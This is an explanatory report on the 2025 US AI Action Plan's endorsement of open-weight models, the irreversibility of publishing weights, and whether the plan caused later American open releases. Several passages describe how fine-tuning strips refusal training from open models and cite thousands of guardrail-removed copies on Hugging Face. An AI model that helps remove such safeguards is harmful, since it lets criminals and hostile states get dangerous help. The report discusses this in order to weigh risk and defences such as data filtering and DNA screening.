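# US Government Promotion of Open-Weight AI Models: The 2025 AI Action Plan and Proliferation Risk

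## What is an open-weight model, and why can its release not be undone?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which endorsed open-weight models. Thirteen days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two under the name gpt-oss, and more American open releases followed. Supporters of open release cite research, privacy and competition, while others worry that criminals and hostile states can download the same models.

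### Weights, and what the public receives

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training produces the weights by adjusting them slightly, over and over, until the model gets better at its task.

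Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of the company's two open models took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The resulting file is roughly 65 gigabytes, fits on a cheap memory stick, and can be copied in minutes. Most of the policy trouble with open weights arises because models are so expensive to make and so quick to copy.

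With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and outsiders send requests and get answers back. How much outsiders can do varies. Bengio and colleagues list the image generator Midjourney, which people can use only through particular applications; Anthropic's Claude 4, which other companies' software can call directly; and OpenAI's GPT-5, which customers can also fine-tune. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It can add a skill, change a style or, most relevant here, remove a habit. But a customer who fine-tunes a closed model does so through the developer's service and never holds the weights.

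Someone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, gets the weights and usually the code needed to run them. The release doesn't include the training data or training code, so the downloader can use, study and alter the model but cannot retrace how the developer made it. A fully open model includes the training data and code as well. In November 2026, a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released a family of six fully open models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that they came with 380 checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code for each stage.

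People often call open-weight models "open source", which causes confusion. In software, an open-source licence permits nearly any use, and anyone can read the code to work out what the program does. Meta's licence for Llama, however, restricts what users may do. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that reading a model's weights tells an expert far less than reading a program's code.

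Licences also give developers limited control over how their models are used. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that is very permissive. Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Llama. A licence gives a developer grounds to sue a violator it can identify, but it does not remove the copy from that person's machine. The risk therefore depends on whether the weights have been released, and it is much the same for fully open models as for those that are only open-weight.

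### What a developer gives up by publishing

Suppose somebody asks a model for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. If the model is closed, the developer has several ways to stop them, together called safeguards. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to. A classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, may block the exchange. Staff who monitor use may notice a suspicious pattern across many requests and ban the account. If the attacker finds a new way past these defences, the developer can fix the weakness for every user at once or, in the worst case, withdraw the model.

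Most safeguards depend on requests passing through the developer's computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests AI models, lists monitoring, classifiers and bans as measures that require control over access, and adds that a developer can never withdraw a model once it is released. A person running a private copy sends nothing to the developer, so the developer has nothing to screen and no account to close. A company serving a closed model can also mark its output as AI-generated, while someone running the weights at home can leave the mark out, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

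After publication, the only safeguards that remain are those built into the weights, most obviously the model's training to refuse certain requests, which further training can undo. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to stop refusing, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models, holds thousands of altered versions of advanced open models with the guardrails deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

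That number of altered copies is poor evidence of harm, because many people dislike refusals for reasons unrelated to crime. But it is decent evidence that getting a model without refusals takes little effort. One skilled person removes the refusals and uploads the result, and everyone else only has to download it. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of leading open models in 2026, safeguards barely interfered.

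A business that fine-tunes a model on ordinary data may also accidentally weaken its safety training, making it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the change.

A sturdier approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the data, especially hazardous biological knowledge. The reasoning is that fine-tuning can easily bring out knowledge that is in the weights but that the model was trained not to reveal, whereas adding a subject that was missing from the training data is much harder. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering held up against malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, since a model trained to write good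 software has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

Keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because attackers still get past the safeguards on closed systems at a high rate. Bateman and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies monitored use and enforced their rules so unevenly that it was hard to know how often the theoretical advantage of closed models showed up in practice. A developer that never looked at how people used its model gives up little by publishing it. Others can add their own protections to a published model, but only those who want safeguards will install them. For example, a bank that builds a customer service tool on gpt-oss can put filters around it, and OpenAI's documentation tells businesses that they may need to.

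### Why nobody can recall the copies

Release runs in one direction. A company can open a closed model whenever it likes, and it can never close an open one.

A release cannot be undone because once people have downloaded the file, copies sit on private disks in many countries and work without an internet connection or any contact with the developer. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Recalling the model would mean tracking down every copy in every jurisdiction. No single government could do that, even for a model released in its own country, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

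A developer that discovers a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Products built on the old weights will have the flaw until their makers update them, and anyone who finds the flaw useful will keep the old file.

Kimi K3, a very large model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was in practice a closed model for a short period before its weights were released. In July 2026 Moonshot offered K3 through its own apps and programming interface, and Kimi's launch announcement promised the full weights by 27 July. During that period Moonshot could have patched the model, restricted it or switched it off. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that the company published the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. Moonshot then no longer had those options. Testing can influence the decision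 to release a model's weights only if it happens before the upload. Developers can give outside auditors early access, or release a model to progressively larger groups, and stop if something goes wrong.

Permanence also has benefits. AISI lists among them that no provider can change or retire an open-weight model that people rely on. A scientist can repeat an experiment three years later with exactly the same model, which users of closed services cannot count on.

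If thieves copied a closed model's weights and spread them, the developer could not recall them either. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case, but they doubted that AI data centres could hold off the most capable attackers.

### Hardware still limits who can run a model

Downloading a model and running it are different things. To answer at a reasonable speed, a computer normally has to keep all the weights in fast memory, and the amount it needs is easy to estimate:

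memory in bytes ≈ number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers shrink a model's file by storing each weight with less precision. The smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion weights, which would take up about 42 gigabytes at 16 bits each, a common precision. OpenAI stores most of them at 4.25 bits and the rest at higher precision, so the file is about 14 gigabytes. The model can therefore run on a decent laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

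Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses the same compact number format. The formula gives about 1.5 terabytes, and the cloud company Lambda puts the actual files at about 1.56, far more than any single chip can hold. Lambda spread the model over 16 GPUs, the specialised processors that run most AI, and Kimi recommends 64 or more for efficient use. According to Kimi's model card, only 104 billion of the weights are active for any given fragment of text, which reduces the arithmetic. But the active weights keep changing, so all of the weights have to be readily accessible.

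| Model | Weights | File size | What it runs on | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1.1 billion | 2.2 GB | a phone | *K2-Horizon* |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | about 14 GB | a computer with 16 GB of memory | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | about 65 GB | one 80 GB GPU | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 1,560 GB | a cluster of 16 GPUs | Lambda |

Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, who can afford the machines and experts needed to fine-tune them. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes large open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion, helped develop their framework. The point about cost is still sound, at least for someone who wants to run such a model privately.

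Hardware requirements limit who can use open-weight models less than they appear to, for two reasons. First, people can rent a cluster by the hour or pay a hosting company for access to a model it already runs. The hosting company can monitor and ban customers, which restores some of the control the developer gave up, but only if the company chooses to use it. Second, smaller machines can run increasingly capable models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the laptop-sized gpt-oss-20b performs about as well as o3-mini, a closed model the company launched earlier the same year.

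An open release therefore spreads a capability to everyone who can run the model, and running it gets cheaper over time. Proliferation risk is the risk that dangerous AI capabilities reach more people in this way, including some who would misuse them or run them carelessly. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or in work on biological weapons. In a loss of control, by contrast, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct.

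### Open releases up to January 2025

The models in this history are weak by the standards of late 2026, but they shaped the debate over open weights. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. It then kept its language models closed until gpt-oss in 2025, though it released some models of other kinds in the meantime, such as the speech recogniser Whisper.

By contrast, the research collaboration BigScience released its BLOOM model along with the data and code, subject to some limits on use. Meta also made open weights a continuing policy with its Llama series, under the restrictive licence described above.

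By 2024 the dispute between supporters and opponents of open release had eased somewhat. That April the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, brought together experts from AI companies, universities and civil society groups. In the resulting paper, Bateman and colleagues wrote that they had no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have withheld. They called this judgement tentative because nobody had a good way to measure a model's overall effects. It covered only the models available by mid-2024, and they expected that some future models would justify tighter restrictions.

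In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before answering. On a number of tests it performed comparably to o1, a closed OpenAI model of the same type. DeepSeek was giving away something close to what a leading American company sold, and no one could recall the copies already in circulation.

When the White House endorsed open weights six months later, people could already download a capable model and use it without a developer's oversight. The plan's effect on proliferation risk therefore depends on whether it led American companies to release models they would otherwise have held back, and whether those releases gave anyone a dangerous capability they could not already get.

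## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan say about open models, and what did the government do?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) makes recommendations to federal agencies and has no legal force of its own. President Trump ordered it in January 2025. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. Open models take up about one page of the plan.

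The White House asked for public comments before it wrote the plan. One came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that builds fully open models. Nathan Lambert helped write that comment and also talked privately with White House staff. On the day the plan came out, he published a line-by-line reading of it, *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, in his newsletter, Interconnects. Lambert campaigns for open models, so his doubts about how much the government could do are more informative than his approval.

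Trump signed three executive orders the day the plan came out. They dealt with permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. FedScoop called the plan's open-model section a "strong endorsement", but none of the orders implemented that section.

### The case for open models

The White House gives three practical reasons for encouraging open models. Startups can adapt them without depending on the provider of a closed model. Businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data they cannot send to another company. And academics often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments.

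The argument about research requires more than open weights, because a scientist who wants to trace an answer back to the documents behind it needs a fully open model, including its training data. The White House pairs "open-source" with "open-weight" throughout the plan and doesn't say whether a release without the data is enough.

The plan also makes a foreign policy argument that open models could become global standards in research and parts of business, which would give them "geostrategic value". The section doesn't explain how, but it would probably work as it does with other software. Once a foreign company has built its products around one family of models, its engineers know the tools and have a reason to stay with them. Chinese companies had a head start. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that startups adapting open models mostly used Alibaba's Qwen, though larger firms were more hesitant.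 The White House doesn't mention China on this page, but it probably had China in mind when it called for "leading open models founded on American values".

"Leading" could mean the best of the open models or the best of all models, open or closed. The best open model can trail the best closed models by months and still meet the needs of a hospital or university laboratory. The section does not ask companies to publish their most capable systems, but the foreign policy argument supports doing so, because foreign developers will presumably pick whichever free model works best.

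The White House wrote in the plan that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Companies do not have to release their models or ask permission to do so. Lambert thought this explained why leading Western companies released so little, since the choice was theirs and releasing a model brought them little business. He concluded that the government could do little about those companies except stay out of their way, and that strong open models would have to come from organisations without the same commercial conflicts.

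The section contains nothing about misuse, or about the fact that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it.

### Five recommended actions

The White House recommends that federal agencies:

- develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy large amounts without signing long contracts;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF);
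- build the foundations for a lasting NAIRR that can serve more researchers and teachers;
- publish a new national strategy for AI research, to guide federal spending;
- hold meetings, through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an arm of the Commerce Department, to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

None of these actions directs a company to release a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability. They also don't fund such a model or set safety conditions for its release.

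The market for computing power comes closest to affecting which models get built. A startup that wants 1,000 GPUs often has to commit for two or three years to get a low price, as Interconnects explains. In a spot market it could pay the going rate for immediate use, and in a forward market it could fix a price now for computing it will need later. Either market would help small developers train models, but it would help those who keep their models closed as much as those who release them openly.

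NAIRR gives modest amounts of computing to many separate projects. Lambert considered this crucial for academic research but not a way to build a great open model, which takes a lot of computing in one place. The NTIA meetings concern demand for open models. If more businesses used them, releasing them might eventually become profitable, but the meetings themselves would not make any new weights available to download.

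### Testing and biosecurity elsewhere in the plan

The White House addresses dangerous capabilities seventeen pages later, in sections that never mention open weights. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's full text in a database of AI laws and policies, warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The White House asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate frontier systems for these risks in partnership with their developers.

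That section does not require developers to take part, require testing before release, or specify what should happen if the results are bad. These omissions matter most for open models, because developers cannot recall the weights if testing reveals a problem after release.

The White House's reason for testing also fits badly with its page on open models. It argues that because America leads in AI, the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have, so testing gives defenders some time to prepare. But if a company published the weights of such a model, adversaries would have it the same day. The White House doesn't raise this problem, though it could have replied that open models would trail the frontier and leave defenders their head start. In another section, it asks agencies to help American developers guard against hackers and disloyal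 insiders. Together, these passages leave each company to decide which of its models to keep secret and which to publish.

The plan's biosecurity section relies on screening DNA orders, a control that works regardless of where an attacker got the model. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist suppliers, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus would probably need to do the same. The White House recommends that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers, and that the government enforce this rather than rely on promises. It also wants suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

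A supplier that screens its orders can catch a dangerous one even if the buyer designed it with an open model whose refusals had been removed. But the requirement to use such suppliers binds only federally funded buyers, so a supplier that doesn't screen could still sell to everyone else. Hacking has no comparable checkpoint, because the attacker doesn't have to order anything from a laboratory.

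### Federal policy before the plan

Federal law did not prevent companies from publishing weights before the plan either. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order covered both open and closed models and did not forbid publication. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

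Biden's order also asked for a study of open weights, and NTIA published the resulting report in July 2024. NTIA looked at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other tools. It judged the evidence too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks by collecting and evaluating evidence, and to be ready to act if they grew, possibly by restricting access to weights. Lambert recalled in Interconnects that the report was far more positive about open models than Biden's order, though it had less power to set the agenda.

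In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first export rule to cover model weights. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with the threshold again set at 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover published weights, because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at that point. The department also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling them would achieve little. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a file to a foreign data centre, but not to post the same file publicly on Hugging Face. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so it never took practical effect.

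Companies that wanted to publish their model weights faced the same federal law after the plan as before it, but the government's attitude had changed. NTIA had advised the government to leave open models alone for the time being and watch them closely, and now the White House wanted more of them. NTIA's job changed from studying the risks of open models to promoting them among small businesses. CAISI's testing of frontier systems continued some of the monitoring, but without NTIA's suggestion that worrying findings might lead to restrictions on weights.

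### What the agencies did

The largest federal sum specifically for open models went to Ai2, three weeks after the plan. On 14 August 2025 Ai2 (2025) announced awards of $152 million to build fully open models for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chip company Nvidia. In NSF's announcement, Kratsios said the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work".

The plan probably had little to do with the award. NSF paid for it through an existing programme for research infrastructure, and a grant of this size takes much longer than three weeks to review. The award record, NSF's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, lists the award's number as 2413244. NSF numbers normally begin with the fiscal year in which the proposal arrived, which would mean Ai2 applied by September 2024, under Biden. Trump's officials still chose to go ahead when other sciences faced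 deep cuts, so the award is evidence of support for open models but weak evidence of a new policy.

The project runs until July 2030, and NSF had committed $18.1 million of its share by June 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that a new computing cluster was coming online. By then, research under the award had produced several models, including Molmo 2, which works with images and video. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat Ai2's earlier 72-billion-parameter model on key tests.

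At $2 an hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4 million. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can account for 82% of a training effort, so the total computing cost might be nearer $23 million. By this rough calculation, the $152 million would let Ai2 build a model of that class, even with salaries and five years of other research to pay for, but Ai2 could not keep up with the leading closed models.

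NAIRR's progress follows the plan more directly. The pilot began in January 2024 and had been due to expire two years later, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). In September 2025 NSF invited proposals for a permanent operations centre in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which cited the plan's recommendation. A year later NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the centre, with $35 million over five years. By then the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

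The new centre will run a national web portal, train users and coordinate the agencies and companies that contribute computing. NSF's call for proposals rules out using the money to buy or operate the main hardware, so the centre will make existing computers easier to use but won't add new ones. NSF is spending more on regional computing hubs. That $100 million programme will begin with ten sites, Bennet (2026) reported in August in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. But it supports AI research in general, and a scientist could use a hub without using an open model.

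There is less to report on the other recommended actions. The research strategy was already under way, as another section of the plan calls it "forthcoming". There appears to be little public record of NTIA's meetings with small businesses. NAIRR helps researchers get computing power contributed by agencies and companies, but it is not the kind of spot or forward market the White House described.

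The Energy Department has gone furthest in promoting open models, although none of the five actions gave it that task. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (Axios, May 2026) reported that Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, would supply models to the national laboratories. In July the department and another American company, Arcee AI, announced that they were developing Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research. On 7 August the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which invites companies, universities and laboratories to contribute models, scientific data and help with fine-tuning.

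The department did not attach a sum of money to the initiative. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) explains that Arcee secured the computing power and will train the model, while government scientists help choose the problems, provide data and judge the results. Arcee planned a model with roughly a trillion parameters and promised to publish the weights later in 2026. The government mainly contributes expertise and material from the national laboratories, such as old simulation code and records of failed experiments. This material could be valuable to Arcee because a company cannot easily collect it from the internet.

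The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives reasons for open weights much like those in the plan. A laboratory may need to run a model on its own computers, keep one version for years and adapt it to a narrow field. The department also warns that institutions using open-weight models still have to provide permissions, isolated test environments and audit logs themselves.

The Department of Energy reviews contributed data in five ways, including for scientific fit and rights to the material. In its announcements, it does not describe any review of the finished model for dangerous capabilities before release. The work begins with areas like materials science, energy and modernising scientific code, where the danger is probably small. The department also hopes to support biology, where such a review would matter more.

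The Genesis work has the best claim to being new policy, since the Energy Department is now helping to make a large open-weight model. But it came a year after the plan and under a separate executive order. For a company deciding in the summer of 2025 whether to publish a frontier model, the plan was almost entirely a signal. It suggested that the administration was unlikely to restrict open weights soon and would approve of companies that released them. Lambert had expected this, writing that the executive branch has limited ways to distribute money or make rules, but that the rest of the government and the private sector pay attention to its signals.

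Nearly fourteen months after the White House called for the United States to develop more open models, advocates were still asking for the same thing. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (September 2026) backed their calls.

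## Did the plan cause the American open releases that followed?

The plan mostly did not cause the American open releases that followed. OpenAI publicly promised an open-weight model 114 days before the White House published the plan, and the larger American releases of 2026 have business explanations that would hold equally well without it. The plan may have sped up one or two of them, most likely Beam, Reflection AI's first open model.

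The plan could have caused a release in three senses. In the strongest, the company would have kept its weights private without the plan. In a weaker sense, the plan hastened a release that was coming anyway. In the weakest, it only legitimised the release by giving the company official approval to cite. This section compares the plan with a White House that said nothing about open models, since federal law already let companies publish weights. It does not consider a White House that opposed open models, which might well have stopped some releases.

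Four kinds of evidence help show whether the plan caused the releases: timing, companies' stated motives, money, and what comparable developers did. The stated motives are the least reliable, because any company has reason to tell a government that it is helping.

### OpenAI decided before the plan

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing model weights. According to Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing the idea and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority". AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) connected the remark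 to the shock of DeepSeek's success.

On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason. Business customers also wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's lead had shrunk enough to make an entirely closed approach hard to justify.

In June Altman postponed the release to later in the summer. On 11 July he said that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed more time for safety tests, and he gave no new date. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August.

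OpenAI had scheduled gpt-oss for July, the week before the plan, and released it 13 days after the plan only because of a safety delay. Without that delay, the plan would not look like the cause of the release.

Companies sometimes act on policies they expect, so the dates alone don't settle the question. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, eight days before Altman's remark, and OpenAI may have guessed that the administration would be friendly to open models, though the order didn't mention them. A friendly government might have reassured OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why Altman made the remark within a fortnight of R1's release, after the company had gone more than five years without publishing an open language model.

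The plan might have affected the exact day OpenAI released gpt-oss. OpenAI had no set release date after 11 July, and a company with a nearly finished model may want to release it when publicity is favorable. But OpenAI also had its own reason to choose early August, since it launched GPT-5, its new closed flagship, two days after gpt-oss. If the plan did speed up the release, it was probably by days, or a few weeks at most.

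### OpenAI credited the plan, after lobbying for it

The best evidence that the plan did contribute to the releases comes from OpenAI. On release day, its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) praised the plan's treatment of open-weight models and said the company had designed its own "to align with US policy priorities". Taken alone, that comes close to saying the policy shaped the product.

However, the statement comes from OpenAI's global affairs team, which deals with governments, and much of it is a pitch to countries choosing between American and Chinese AI. It also quotes OpenAI's advice to the people who wrote the plan.

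OpenAI gave that advice on 13 March 2025, 18 days before it announced its open model. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, called the question of open or closed AI "a false choice" in the submission and argued that giving developers in friendly countries ready access to open models would strengthen America's advantage. He took R1 as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He also asked that controls on model weights, "if any", balance protecting American intellectual property against promoting American models over Chinese ones.

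OpenAI was about to publish weights when it asked the government to control them lightly. The government then endorsed publishing weights, and OpenAI cited the endorsement when it published. The credit it gave in August is therefore weak evidence of its motives in March.

OpenAI's influence on the White House is also doubtful. Lehane made the case for open models in a section about exports, after a long request for protection from state AI laws. Many others also argued for open models. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, and according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025), companies and academic groups praised open-source AI. Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) argued that open systems make AI more efficient and more widely adopted. The AI Alliance, a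 coalition that IBM and Meta launched, wanted the government to favour open models in its own work and to formalise NAIRR, the research computing programme, and the plan adopted the NAIRR idea. Industry as a whole probably influenced the plan's page on open models, but no single letter is likely to have been decisive.

Another, simpler explanation for the close timing is that DeepSeek influenced both releases. Its R1 model gave OpenAI a commercial reason to publish weights and the White House a political reason to want American open-weight models, so the plan and gpt-oss would tend to arrive around the same time even if neither affected the other.

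The plan did give supporters of open models something to cite. In Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called gpt-oss "critically important" and cited the plan's call for stronger American open models. If some of Altman's colleagues still had doubts in July, a White House endorsement may have helped the people arguing for release. This is speculation, but an endorsement would normally help legitimise a decision in this way.

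### Why a company would give a model away

Interconnects attributed the shortage of Western open models to the fact that releasing one brought a leading company little business. A developer that sells access to a model loses a sale whenever a customer runs the weights on its own hardware or buys access from a hosting company that paid nothing for the training. Competitors can also study the model and copy whatever is new in it.

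OpenAI limited what it gave up by releasing gpt-oss. The analyst Dylan Patel observed that the company had built the model only from publicly known architectural parts, so that competitors would learn little from it (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). OpenAI also kept its training data, training methods and best models private. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described open models as complementary to its other products.

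In return, OpenAI could reach customers it had been missing. Axios reported that OpenAI was pitching gpt-oss to countries that wanted local data storage. Cloud companies other than Microsoft, including Amazon, could offer OpenAI's models for the first time. Goldman also considered the release a strategic response to Chinese open models, although OpenAI said it was giving users what they wanted.

Releasing weights for free makes more financial sense for a company that earns its money from something other than models. Running a language model takes both weights and computing power. If the weights are free, customers have more left to spend on computing, which benefits the companies that sell it. Economists call products that people use together complements, and companies have long made one cheap to sell more of the other.

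### Nvidia and Ai2 were already publishing

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that run AI, is the clearest example. It published the weights of Nemotron-4 340B, then a very large open model, in June 2024, thirteen months before the plan, and has continued the series since. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* describes a later model with 550 billion weights, optimised for NVFP4, Nvidia's own compact number format. The format makes the model faster and cheaper to host, and gives adopters a reason to buy Nvidia's hardware.

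Nvidia would want good free models in circulation regardless of the White House's view of them. It also funds other developers of these models, having provided half of Ai2's $152 million award and invested in Reflection.

Ai2 is a non-profit with no commercial motive. It released its first Olmo language models in February 2024. Trump's science adviser presented the August 2025 award as the plan in action, but Ai2 had probably applied for the money under Biden. The award should help Ai2 build more and better models, but it did not affect whether Ai2 would publish them, because Ai2 publishes everything.

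### Meta moved the other way

Until 2025 Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights. On 30 July 2025, one week after the plan, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The company was then building a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose Muse models were closed at first.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. According to *小扎高调开战闭源AI！推30B智能体模型，消费级显卡就能跑，杨立昆点赞* (茄子, 2026), this was the first time Meta had opened a model's weights since founding the new group, which is correct if some research models are excluded. On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. Chen (2026) called the release a reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

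Meta, the leading American open developer, kept its main models closed for most of the year after the plan. This counts against the view that the plan had a large effect, because an endorsement strong enough to bring new companies into open release should also have been strong enough to keep Meta there.

Meta's stated reasons for returning to open weights were mostly competition and access. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg, more than a year after the plan, was still asking the United States to lower its barriers to open-source models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) emphasises the freedom to run an advanced model at home on a pair of Apple desktop computers and adds that open weights help safety research,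 but it doesn't mention the plan.

Meta still keeps its best model closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta released Muse Spark Open, the older model, only days after it had a better one to sell, the closed flagship Muse Wonder.

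The licence protects Meta's business too. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, explains that any company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to Muse Spark Open as a service. Meta sells access to its own models, so this stops large hosting companies from using Muse Spark Open to undercut it without its agreement.

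Kitson links Meta's strategy to the European Union's AI Act, which excuses open-source models from some documentation if they don't pose systemic risks. That exemption might have mattered for Glimmer, which is small and has a permissive licence. Muse Spark Open is much larger and its licence restricts commercial use, so it probably doesn't qualify.

### Two start-ups built on open weights

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. On 15 July, eight days before the plan, she announced $2 billion in funding and said that the company's first product would have a significant open-source component. That product, Tinker, appeared in October. It is a paid service for fine-tuning open-weight models, so the company benefits when good free models are available. Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. Because Murati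 announced the company's strategy before the plan was published, the plan could not have inspired it, and that strategy is enough to explain Inkling's release.

Reflection AI's case is harder to judge. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded the company in March 2024, and at first it built AI agents that write software. In October 2025, eleven weeks after the plan, it announced a $2 billion funding round led by Nvidia and said it would build large open models. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company agreed in May 2026 to supply models to the Energy Department and the Department of War. Reflection presented Beam, its first open model, on 5 October 2026 and published the weights on 16 October.

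Here the timing fits. Reflection changed direction after the plan, soon enough for the plan to have mattered, and the government became a customer.

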